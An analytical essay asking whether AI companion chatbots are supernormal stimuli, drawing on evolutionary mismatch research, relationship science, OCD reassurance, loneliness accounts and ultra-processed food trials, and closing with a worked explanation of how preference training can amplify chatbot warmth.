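Writers on AI companions often use "supernormal stimulus" and "evolutionary mismatch" as if they meant the same thing. In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) define an evolutionary mismatch as a condition that is more common or more severe because an organism is poorly adapted to a novel environment. Under a definition quoted in *Why monkeys do not get multiple sclerosis (spontaneously)*, a mismatch occurs when the environment has changed so that a trait no longer produces its "selected effects" (the effects that led natural selection to favour it), or produces them less well. The term excludes mismatches that arise within one lifetime, for which Griffiths and Bourrat (2023) use separate names in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*.

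An exaggerated signal is only one cause of evolutionary mismatch. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles exaggerate the colour, gloss and size of a female. They also describe frogs in urban wetlands that breed less because the chorus of other frogs is too faint, and moths that steer by street lamps instead of the moon. Migrating thrushes hit windows while flying as they evolved to.

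A mismatch can occur without a supernormal stimulus. Kaplan, Palitsky and Raison (2025), in *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse*, compare AI to the plastic bags that green sea turtles swallow because they look like jellyfish. A bag that looks enough like a jellyfish can fool a turtle without looking better than one. Kaplan and colleagues think people make a similar mistake with machines, by treating anything that appears conscious as conscious.

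A supernormal stimulus can also occur without a mismatch. A cuckoo chick exploits reed warblers with its calls in their natural environment. A gull chick that pecks at a rod for 30 seconds comes to no harm.

The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. If chatbots affect people as plastic bags affect turtles, the problem is the chatbots' resemblance to people, and even a cool, unhelpful chatbot could mislead its users. Making it obvious that chatbots are machines would then help more than making them less warm. If the problem is that chatbots exaggerate the social cues people respond to, a label may do little, since a person can know that a chatbot is software and still prefer it.

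Lea and colleagues say that researchers must show three things before attributing a condition to mismatch. The condition must be more common or more severe in the novel environment than in one similar to the ancestral environment. It must depend on a particular feature that differs between the two, and a mechanism must connect that feature to the harm. Heart disease largely meets this standard. It is rare in societies that live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming, whose members get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial countries. Researchers also know several ways in which activity protects the heart. Even so, biologists have found only a handful of clear cases in which a gene that past selection favoured now causes disease. One is a variant that protects against a parasite common in Africa but raises the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

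Nobody has come close to demonstrating evolutionary mismatch with AI companions. Distress alone wouldn't be enough, because, as Yong and colleagues point out, evolved systems normally produce anxiety under threat and pain after a loss. *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026) shows how loosely researchers can apply the term. In the study, 519 participants imagined that a manufacturer wanted them to reset a faulty home robot, which begged them not to erase its memories. Each participant saw a human face, an ambiguous one or a plainly robotic one. People who generally attribute minds to things were less willing to reset the robot. The researchers called the results consistent with evolutionary mismatch. But the experiment had no ancestral comparison and did not show that reluctance harmed anyone, and making the face more human, the most obvious cue, had no significant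 effect on the decision.

### The social signals a chatbot can exceed

If chatbots are supernormal stimuli, they must produce some signal more strongly than people do. A person has to give something up to send any of the six most likely signals, and that sacrifice is what makes them informative.

| Signal | What it costs a person | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Sleep, work and time with others | You matter more than other demands |
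| Attention | The chance to attend to someone else | Interest in you in particular |
| Agreement | A reputation for good judgement, if you turn out to be wrong | Your view has survived someone else's scrutiny |
| Speed of reply | Dropping whatever they were doing | Your message comes first |
| Self-disclosure | The risk of gossip or ridicule | They trust you |
| Apparent certainty | Credibility, if they turn out to be wrong | They have good grounds |

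A chatbot can produce all six with almost no effort, so they no longer indicate what they would in a friend. Suppose a sensible friend agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 30% when you are wrong. If you start out 50% confident that you are right, the friend's agreement should raise your confidence to 75%. If a chatbot agrees 98% of the time when you are right and 90% when you are wrong, its agreement should raise your confidence from 50% to only about 52%. Someone who responds to the chatbot's agreement as they would to the friend's will become too confident.

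Relationship science, the branch of psychology that studies close relationships, gives a reason to expect such a response. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies the field's intimacy process model to chatbots. In this model, one person reveals something personal, another responds, and closeness grows if the first person feels understood, validated and cared for, which psychologists call perceived responsiveness. Because closeness depends on this perception, a chatbot does not have to care about anyone for the process to work. Some users know they are talking to software and still enjoy the relationship. One Replika user wrote of knowing "in the back of my head" that the companion was an app, but being genuinely happy with it.

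Chatbots clearly exceed people on availability, since they never sleep or have other commitments, but it is less clear that they do so on every signal. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, people who read an advertisement for a companion rated it as more available and less judgmental when they thought it was an AI. Chatbots may only match people on self-disclosure, which carries some risk for a person. In a four-week study with more than 300,000 messages, the text version of ChatGPT disclosed about as much as its human users did.

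An exaggerated signal doesn't always draw a stronger response, either. When people evaluated written replies to short accounts of personal experiences, they rated AI replies as more compassionate and responsive than human ones, even those from trained crisis-line workers. But in another experiment, participants had live 20-minute conversations with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants found the human partners more responsive and likeable. That chatbot was weaker than current ones, which may explain some of the difference.

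Smith and colleagues suggest another explanation. People enjoy being chosen, especially by someone selective, but a chatbot gives its full attention to anyone who downloads it. If they are right, people may eventually value unlimited approval less, and their response would peak as the gull chicks' response to thicker rods did. Some users, however, say they value the lack of demands. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults, some of whom described one-sided relationships that let them focus almost entirely on their own needs. It suggests that this could make the compromises of a human relationship seem less worthwhile. That would be a serious harm, though interviews alone cannot establish that the chatbot caused it.

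### Reassurance in obsessive–compulsive disorder

Zaboski and colleagues' proposal about reassurance comes closest to meeting all four criteria, at least in theory. In their account, the natural signal is a relative's answer to an anxious question, and a chatbot exaggerates how certain the answer sounds.

It also describes how reassurance can interfere with exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for the disorder. In this treatment, a patient faces something frightening without performing the usual ritual. A patient who fears infection might touch a door handle and then neither wash nor ask whether it was safe. The patient expects a disaster and none comes. According to current theory, this surprise creates a new association that competes with the old fear. Reassurance can end the uncertainty too early for the patient to learn from it. Zaboski and colleagues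 use the term "therapeutic friction" for the delay, discomfort and doubt that a patient's surroundings normally impose.

They propose to measure the speed of an answer from system logs, its certainty by how much hedging it contains, and its specificity by how closely raters think it fits the patient's fear. Their measure of repeatability works less well because they define it as the number of times a patient returns to the same worry, which describes the patient's behaviour rather than the stimulus. Using it to show that the chatbot is supernormal would make the argument circular again. A better measure would be the number of times a source will answer, and one of their proposed experiments varies this by capping how often a patient can regenerate an answer.

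That experiment would deliver every answer through the same channel but vary whether it was hedged or confident, general or tailored, and immediate or delayed. The hypothesis would fail if these properties made no difference, or if the channel still mattered after controlling for them. A second study would compare similar reassurance from people and from chatbots in the same patients. If the hypothesis is right, patients will seek reassurance again sooner after asking a chatbot than after asking a person.

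The proposal also predicts a weak effect in people who compulsively pull out their hair. They get relief mainly from the act itself, so a more certain answer would do little to relieve them. It further predicts that a person who answered every question instantly, confidently and without limit would interfere with treatment just as a chatbot would.

### Novels, dogs, therapists and courtiers

Criteria that counted every pleasant companion as a supernormal stimulus would be useless, so it is worth trying them on some familiar cases.

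A novel contains more love affairs, conflicts and secrets than most people encounter in a year. *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?* argues that the features that make fiction enjoyable are very close to supernormal stimuli. It is easy to show that fiction exaggerates the number of dramatic events, but harder to show that people respond more strongly to characters than to real people, because most readers do not prefer characters to the people they know. Some readers do fall in love with characters. In *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, many of these people described characters as more attractive than real people could be, but perhaps the most common theme was emotional security. One said that fictional characters "cannot disappoint you". Characters can offer this security without exaggerating any signal, because it comes from the absence of a risk. Some of the appeal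 of AI companions may also come from the absence of that risk.

A dog is nearly always pleased to see its owner and never criticises. Barrett counts puppies among the things that exploit human fondness for babies, so a dog may well meet the first two criteria, and for some owners the third. But it does owners no obvious harm. It also needs food and walks whether or not its owner feels like providing them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions, too, make people want to look after them, while Smith and colleagues object that chatbots have no tangible needs to meet. Both can be right, because a chatbot can prompt people for care that it does not need, as the Pocket Pet did with far simpler technology.

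Therapists give a client more undivided attention than most friends can, but only for a fixed time and a fee. Good therapists also challenge the client and aim to become unnecessary. A company could design a chatbot the same way. Kaplan and colleagues imagine a future AI therapist that limits how often a dependent patient can contact it.

The courtier best fits the definition of a supernormal stimulus. Honest approval is the natural signal and flattery exaggerates it. A ruler who rewards flatterers over honest advisers is responding more strongly to the exaggeration, and makes bad decisions as a result. Flattery is far older than computers, so a person can be a supernormal stimulus too. Chatbots make flattery that once required a court available to anyone with a phone. Their flattery may also be harder to discount, because some users regard chatbots as more impartial than human advisers,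 whereas a ruler can guess that a courtier wants land or a title.

### Loneliness as a rival explanation

People may also turn to AI companions because they lack company. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) explain the turn to AI companions mainly by social conditions. Governments have cut mental health services, welfare and community infrastructure, and companies sell cheap substitutes to the people left without them. Muldoon and Parke place AI companions in a "loneliness economy" that treats isolation as a private problem with a commercial solution. They cite a 2018 UK survey in which 40% of people aged 16 to 24 said they felt lonely often or very often, and note that demand for companion apps surged when the pandemic kept people apart.

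They also describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". A user wants to feel less lonely, but a company earns more if the user remains dependent on the app, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. This argument doesn't require the companion to exaggerate social signals, since a mediocre one could make money if its customers had nobody else to talk to.

Muldoon and Parke's account is limited because it excludes general assistants such as ChatGPT, which most people who use AI for company use. They deliberately leave these out because the companies behind them have different financial incentives. They accept that people are biologically predisposed to treat humanlike machines as social beings, but they emphasise features we would not predict from biology, such as companions designed around racial and gender stereotypes of servitude.

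The pandemic surge and the rapid growth in companion chatbots since 2022 are not conclusive evidence either way. The surge favours their account, because people had less company in 2020 but the same instincts. The growth in chatbots is harder to attribute to loneliness alone, because the technology improved greatly over the same period.

A better test would start with people who already have plenty of company. If loneliness drives demand for AI companions, these people should have little interest in them, and lonely users should lose interest once they have reliable human company. If exaggerated signals drive demand, sociable people should be drawn in too, and demand should shift when a developer changes how warm a chatbot is or how often it agrees with users. Finding that lonely people use chatbots more would not separate the two explanations, just as a hungry person's greater enjoyment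 of plain bread doesn't make bread a supernormal stimulus. The test should compare how strongly people respond to a chatbot and to a person.

Researchers could measure that gap by randomly giving some participants regular access to a friendly human correspondent and separately varying how warm and agreeable everyone's chatbot is. The correspondent would have to be about as easy to reach as the chatbot, or participants might choose the chatbot only because nobody else was awake. The study would also need to follow people for months, because heavy use could cause loneliness, for instance by taking time away from friends. The two explanations may also reinforce each other. Smith and colleagues describe a model in which most people at first feel that a chatbot is human and then remind themselves that it is a machine, but lonely people tend to skip the reminder. In that case, exaggerated signals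 would most strongly affect the lonely people Muldoon and Parke are worried about.

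## Hyperpalatable food: definition, trials and dispute

Most essays that call chatbots supernormal stimuli compare them to junk food. Food has an advantage over plaster eggs and teddy bears as a comparison because nutrition researchers have quantified its properties, fed people manufactured and natural versions, and measured how much they ate. People ate more on some manufactured diets, but the popular explanation, that the food tastes too good to stop eating, is less well supported.

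### The thresholds

For years, researchers called a food hyperpalatable if it belonged to a type that people seemed to overeat, such as sweets or fast food. Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, proposed numerical criteria instead. They sorted foods that earlier studies had described as highly palatable into three clusters by nutrient content, and set two nutrient thresholds for each at roughly the lowest values in the cluster. A food counts as hyperpalatable if it passes both thresholds for any one cluster. The criteria captured 70 of the 75 foods from the earlier studies, according to Bernardino, Regalado and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?*.

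Two examples with typical nutrient values show how this works. The first is a packet of cream-filled chocolate biscuits, which contains 480 kilocalories (kcal), 20 g of fat, 38 g of sugar, 32 g of other carbohydrate and 0.7 g of salt per 100 g. Fat supplies about 9 kcal per gram and carbohydrate about 4, and salt is about 40% sodium.

- Fat: 20 × 9 = 180 kcal, which is 38% of 480.
- Sugar: 38 × 4 = 152 kcal, or 32%.
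- Other carbohydrate: 32 × 4 = 128 kcal, or 27%.
- Sodium: 0.7 ÷ 2.5 = 0.28 g, or 0.28% of the weight.

The second is a home-made omelette of three eggs, 10 g of unsalted butter and 1 g of salt. It weighs 161 g and contains 287 kcal, of which 202 kcal (70%) come from its 22.4 g of fat. The eggs contain 0.21 g of sodium and the salt adds 0.40 g, so sodium makes up 0.38% of the weight.

| Cluster | Thresholds | Biscuits | Omelette |
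|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat; at least 0.30% sodium by weight | 38%; 0.28% (no) | 70%; 0.38% (yes) |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat; more than 20% from sugar | 38%; 32% (yes) | 70%; under 2% (no) |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate; at least 0.20% sodium by weight | 27%; 0.28% (no) | under 2%; 0.38% (no) |

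In the last row, carbohydrate excludes sugar and fibre. The definition also excludes drinks, as de Moraes, Hay and colleagues explain in *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population* (2023).

Both foods qualify, although nobody designed the omelette to be hyperpalatable. With half the salt, the omelette would contain 0.26% sodium and would no longer qualify. The criteria also covered 62% of the 7,757 foods in a US database, including some low-fat products and vegetables cooked in cream, according to the abstract reproduced by TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems.

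Many products far exceed the minimum, however. In *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025) analysed 314,229 foods from 17 countries and found that hyperpalatable items exceeded the thresholds by 70% to 229%. The biscuits exceed the 20% fat threshold by almost 90%. These thresholds let researchers measure the product independently of how people respond to it, which the literature on AI companions has no way to do.

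### Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed

"Hyperpalatable" describes what is in a food, while "ultra-processed" describes how and why it was made. The Nova system sorts foods into four groups: unprocessed or minimally processed foods, culinary ingredients such as oil and salt, processed foods, and ultra-processed foods. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations, mostly of cheap ingredients and additives. Nova does not classify foods by their nutrients, so a diet cola and a frozen pizza can both be ultra-processed.

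Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed foods overlap heavily. In *Nutrients or processing?*, Dicken, Batterham and Brown (2024) classified 2,665 foods from a British dietary survey and found that 1,246 (47%) were hyperpalatable, of which 994 (80%) were also ultra-processed. Ultra-processed foods can fall short of the hyperpalatability thresholds, as gummy sweets do because they contain hardly any fat or sodium. Bernardino and colleagues examined 13,025 ultra-processed products sold in Italy and found wide variation in both nutrients and hyperpalatability, even within groups that earlier research had linked to similar health risks.

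A trial that compares ultra-processed food with home cooking therefore changes several things at once. If people eat more of the ultra-processed food, the cause could be the combination of nutrients, the texture, the additives or something else.

### How companies tune a product

A company can find the best level of sugar for a drink by asking tasters how much they like versions with different amounts. Liking usually rises with sweetness, levels off and then falls. The American market researcher Howard Moskowitz popularised the term "bliss point" for the top of this curve. For plain sugar water, the average peak is often around 10% sugar, roughly the sweetness of cola, though some people prefer much sweeter drinks. Salt has a similar peak in many foods.

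A bliss point is therefore an intermediate optimum, like the rod thickness at which gull chicks pecked most. A company that keeps adding sugar will eventually make its drink less popular. The peak also depends on the person and the occasion. According to *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, how palatable someone finds a food changes with monotony and with the body's needs.

The effect of monotony is called sensory-specific satiety. As people eat a food, their liking for its taste declines more than their liking for foods they haven't eaten, which is why someone who doesn't want any more roast chicken may still want dessert. The psychologist Barbara Rolls and colleagues demonstrated this in the early 1980s and found that people ate more when a meal offered several different foods. A company can exploit the effect by selling many flavours or combining contrasting textures. It may also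 avoid a single strong flavour that people soon tire of, even if they enjoy the first bite.

Companies can also change how fast people eat. Soft food needs less chewing, so people eat more of it before they feel full. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* describes a trial in which each participant spent two weeks on a diet designed to be eaten quickly and two weeks on one designed to be eaten slowly. Both diets got about 95% of their calories from ultra-processed food. An expert quoted in Nutrition Insight's *Ultra-processed food texture can reduce calorie intake, suggests new clinical research* put the difference in intake at more than 350 kcal a day. In an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, people who ate less because their food was chewier did not make up for it later. Processing alone cannot explain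 these results, since nearly all the food in both trials was ultra-processed.

In a review in The Milbank Quarterly, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) argue that food companies and cigarette makers have used the same five engineering strategies.

| Strategy | Cigarettes | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Dose optimization | Controlling the nicotine in each cigarette | Adjusting sugar, fat and salt |
| Delivery speed | Smoke carries nicotine to the brain within seconds | Soft, quickly digested food |
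| Hedonic engineering | Menthol and other flavourings | Flavourings, crunch and creaminess |
| Environmental ubiquity | Cigarettes on sale almost everywhere | Snacks at checkouts, offices and petrol stations |
| Deceptive reformulation | "Light" cigarettes | "Low-fat" products with added sugar |

Gearhardt and colleagues conclude that ultra-processed foods are addictive substances that hijack human biology. Their comparison of methods is more convincing than this conclusion, because two industries can use the same techniques on products of very different strength, and food has no single ingredient equivalent to nicotine. The first and third strategies resemble the way supernormal stimuli are supposed to work. But selling a product everywhere makes it easier to get without exaggerating any signal, and a misleading label mainly affects what the buyer believes.

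### The first inpatient trial

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment. Ten men and ten women lived for four weeks in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for two weeks each, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals on the two diets were similar in total calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, fibre and sodium.

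People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. The extra calories all came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake hardly differed. Protein made up a slightly lower share of the ultra-processed diet, so people may have eaten more to get enough of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that this effect could explain at most about half of the extra intake.

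The paper mentions earlier suggestions that manufacturers give ultra-processed foods "supernormal appetitive properties". But participants rated the ultra-processed meals only 5 points higher for pleasantness on a 100-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their ratings of hunger and fullness did not differ significantly either, after the researchers adjusted for how much participants had eaten. With only 20 people, the trial could have missed a modest difference in pleasantness, but food so delicious that people cannot stop eating it should have produced a bigger one.

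Two other differences were much clearer. People ate the ultra-processed meals about 17 kcal a minute faster, and the solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. When drinks were counted, the meals had the same calories per gram, but only because the researchers had dissolved fibre supplements in drinks served with the ultra-processed food, and drinks do little to make people feel full.

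The effect also varied over the four weeks. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their metabolism, where they ate from a separate menu. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 kcal on the other. The menu or the unusual setting may explain why ultra-processed food did not lead them to eat noticeably more on those days.

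*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026) reanalysed what the participants had chosen to eat. On the unprocessed diet, they ate about 57% more food by weight but took in fewer calories, according to Nutrition Insight's *Unprocessed diets lead to eating more foods but fewer calories*. They had filled up on fruit and vegetables. Dicken and colleagues cite another analysis, in which energy density explained about 45% of the extra calories from solid food on the ultra-processed diet and hyperpalatability about 42%. Both analyses looked for patterns in meals the participants had already eaten, and energy-dense foods are often hyperpalatable too, so neither could establish which property caused the overeating.

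### Later trials

A small Japanese trial found an even larger effect. Nine men with overweight or obesity ate 814 more kcal a day during a week on an ultra-processed diet, according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*. In her review, Nestle (2024) notes that the researchers attributed the difference to less chewing. But the participants knew which diet they were on, and the diets also differed in fibre.

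In a longer British trial, 55 adults with overweight or obesity received food to eat at home, with eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one. Both diets followed national healthy-eating guidelines. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that people lost about 1% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the minimally processed one. So a largely ultra-processed diet does not necessarily make people gain weight.

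The ultra-processed diets in both studies still had a higher energy density, by 55% in the Japanese trial and 24% in the British one, according to slides from a meeting at the US National Academies. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* argues that this difference confounds these two trials and the 2019 NIH trial, so none of them can show that processing itself caused the results.

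*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a trial in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, with four weeks in between. The researchers matched the diets on 22 characteristics, including energy density and many vitamins and minerals, senior author Brenda Davy told HealthDay (*Could ultra processed foods trigger overeating in teens*). They also fixed the amount of food, giving each participant enough to keep their weight steady. After each diet, participants could eat as much as they wanted from a buffet of ultra-processed and other foods.

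The previous diet had no effect on how much the group ate at the buffet or on which kind of food they chose. Participants aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 22 to 25 did not. The researchers called this age analysis exploratory, and the groups were so small that it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The trial tested whether two weeks of ultra-processed food increases appetite afterwards. In the NIH trial, people overate while they were being served ultra-processed food, so both results can be right.

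### Separating energy density from hyperpalatability

Kevin Hall, who led the first NIH trial, then designed another to find out which property mattered. He planned four diets of one week each, in varying order. This table gives their composition, taken from the slides of a talk, Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*.

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Energy density without drinks (kcal per gram) |
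|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable food | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, less hyperpalatable food | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, low density, less hyperpalatable food | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |

The talk covered interim results from the first 18 of a planned 36 participants. They ate about 1,000 kcal more a day on the dense diet with more hyperpalatable food than on the minimally processed diet. Hall told Bonnie Liebman in a Nutrition Action interview that they also gained about two pounds in a week. On the dense diet with less hyperpalatable food, they still overate, though perhaps by less. They did not overeat on the low-density ultra-processed diet.

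The slides also show differences of about 630, 200 and 170 kcal, which add up to the full 1,000. If these are the steps from each diet to the next, raising energy density added about 630 kcal, while adding hyperpalatable food and replacing minimally processed food with low-density ultra-processed food each added less than a third as much. The two smaller differences were not statistically significant.

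Hall has since described the finished trial's main result, without figures, in *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview with the Institute of Food Technologists' magazine. People still overate on the energy-dense, more hyperpalatable diet. Reducing both energy density and hyperpalatability prevented this, even though about 80% of the calories still came from ultra-processed food. The reduced diet also contained many dyes, emulsifiers and other additives, so these are unlikely to be a major cause of overeating.

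The trial is better evidence about the effect of energy density than about the effect of hyperpalatability. Hyperpalatable food supplied 74% of calories in the diets with more of it and 56% in the diets with less, whereas energy density nearly doubled. The trial also had no ultra-processed diet with low energy density and plenty of hyperpalatable food, so it can't show whether hyperpalatable food would make people overeat if it were as bulky as vegetables.

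In the interim results, people again rated the meals on all four diets about equally pleasant, but this time they also ate them at about the same speed. Hall told IFT that "hyperpalatable" may be a misnomer, since the definition is based on nutrients and participants did not find the meals that met it any tastier.

### Liking and wanting

Research on reward suggests one way people could eat more of something without enjoying it more. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, called the pleasure of a reward "liking" and the drive to get it "wanting". Rats show liking in their faces. As human babies do, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

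In the late 1980s, Berridge, Robinson and a colleague destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many researchers then thought produced pleasure. The rats lost the drive to eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar, a sign of pleasure. In another experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by electrically stimulating their brains, but the rats showed no greater pleasure in the taste. In later work, mice with unusually high dopamine levels pursued a sweet reward more eagerly, again without showing more signs of liking it.

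These experiments show that wanting can change without liking. The NIH trials measured pleasantness and intake but could not isolate wanting, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* reports that ultra-processed foods generally prompt a stronger urge to approach them than less processed foods do, which fits the idea. Energy density is a simpler explanation, because someone who eats a normal-sized plate of denser food takes in more calories whether or not they feel a stronger urge to eat.

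The distinction between enjoying a product and being driven to return to it affects how to test a supposed supernormal stimulus. An experimenter who measures only enjoyment could miss a strong drive to return, or could mistake that drive for enjoyment if they measure only consumption.

### Ludwig's objection and the replies

In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, Ludwig (2026) argues that the concept of hyperpalatability is circular because researchers define hyperpalatable foods by combinations of nutrients linked to overeating, then explain the overeating by saying that the foods are too palatable. He also cites a review of food reward research which concluded that "palatability affects what one eats but does not reflect how much one eats", and points out that many common binge foods, such as bread, popcorn and sugary cereal, are fairly bland.

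Fazzino and colleagues' thresholds partly answer the charge that the definition is circular. The researchers drew their original list from foods that others had already described as highly palatable, so the definition began with other people's judgments. But once the thresholds were fixed, anyone could use them to classify a new food without knowing how much of it people eat, then test the prediction that people overeat it, which could prove wrong. De Moraes and colleagues cite a study in which adults who ate more hyperpalatable food, mainly the kind high in carbohydrate and sodium, were more likely to gain weight over a year.

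The thresholds still don't measure taste. Ludwig calls bread and popcorn bland, but De Moraes and colleagues list both as hyperpalatable. Their survey in Rio de Janeiro also suggests that the category does little to distinguish binges from other eating. Hyperpalatable food supplied an average of 70% of calories during binges, 63% at other meals for people with binge eating disorder, and 56% for people without an eating disorder.

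Researchers disagree about whether tastier food makes people eat more. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* cites studies in which intake rose with palatability. The reanalysis of the first NIH trial suggests another reply to Ludwig, because palatability could raise calorie intake without raising the weight of food eaten, for example by leading someone to choose pizza over vegetables. But participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals significantly more pleasant overall, so palatability would have had to affect intake through choices between foods within a meal.

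Ludwig prefers a metabolic explanation. Processing breaks down the structure of starchy and sugary foods, so the body digests them faster. In one blinded experiment, researchers gave people two meals with the same calories and main nutrients, but one contained faster-digesting carbohydrate. Four hours after eating that meal, participants had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in a brain region involved in craving than after the other meal. The meals were equally sweet, so sweetness could not have caused the difference.

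A newer clinical trial offers some support. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the trial compared an ultra-processed meal with a less processed one that had almost identical nutrients. The ultra-processed meal caused a substantially larger rise in insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate, and these differences correlated with brain responses to pictures of food. However, a larger rise in insulin after one meal doesn't establish that people will eat more over weeks or months.

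The first NIH trial also poses a problem for Ludwig's account. According to Hall's slides, the diets matched in glycemic load, an estimate of how much a meal raises blood sugar, yet people still ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed one. Energy density has the best experimental support of the proposed causes, and eating rate has good support from the trials that varied texture. If these factors explain the overeating, the critics mentioned in the previous section were right to doubt their own main example, because people can overeat manufactured food without any natural taste signal having become irresistible.

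### What carries over to chatbots

Preference training and soft drink development both favour whatever people rate most highly. Users prefer moderately relationship-seeking models, which suggests that warmth, like sugar, may have a bliss point, an intermediate level that people like most. Taste tests can miss that a drink that tastes best at the first sip may be cloying by the end of the can, and ratings based on short chats have the same weakness.

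People can also consume more than they need. In the first NIH trial, people took in more energy than they used and gained weight, although they reported no more hunger. Someone could likewise keep talking to a chatbot after getting the help or company they came for. Hall and colleagues could estimate the calories that would keep each participant's weight steady by measuring their resting energy use and multiplying it by 1.6. But no test can measure how much conversation someone needs in a day, so no one can say when they have had too much.

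Researchers have not agreed on a unit of social intake comparable to the calorie. An extra 500 kcal is the same amount of energy whether it comes from biscuits or eggs, and a person who keeps eating more than they burn will gain weight. Researchers could count a chatbot user's minutes, messages or personal disclosures, but one user might spend an hour rehearsing an apology to a friend while another spends it avoiding that friend, so hours of company cannot be added up as calories can. Because time is limited, researchers can still ask what an hour with a chatbot replaced.

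In the food trials, calories per gram had a much clearer effect on overeating than taste, which had received most of the blame. Warmth and flattery have likewise received most of the attention in chatbots, but instant replies at any hour might do more to keep people talking. Testing this would require varying warmth and availability separately, and recording both how much people enjoyed the conversations and how often they came back. Ratings of individual replies would not be enough, because they mainly measure enjoyment.

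## Why training on ratings could exaggerate social signals

A soft drink company has to mix each new recipe and pay people to taste it, but a chatbot developer can automate the testing, because a reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Training a chatbot to raise those scores can turn people's slight preference for warmth into a much warmer chatbot. Whether it does depends mainly on how hard the developer optimizes and on whether people's approval keeps rising with warmth or falls after a certain point.

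### From choices to scores

Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Suppose a rater reads a user's message x and two possible answers, A and B. The probability that the rater picks A is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The developer adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula's predictions fit the raters' choices.

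### From scores to a new chatbot

The developer then trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. For each message, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

(average reward) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The policy π is the set of probabilities with which the chatbot gives each possible answer, and π₀ is the policy it started with. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β means harder optimization. The best possible policy, π*, is

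π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π*(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to message x, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Real training only approximates this result.

Suppose the starting chatbot's answers vary in warmth along a bell curve, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each extra point of warmth adds 0.2 to the reward, so an answer one point warmer than another wins about 55% of comparisons. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with warmth w by exp(2w), apart from the constant Z. This slides the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape, and the mean rises by

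(reward per point × variance) / β = (0.2 × 1) / 0.1 = 2 points

to 7. The average answer is now warmer than about 98% of the original ones. Yet if raters compared answers from the two versions, they would pick the new one only about 60% of the time. A slight preference has produced a large shift.

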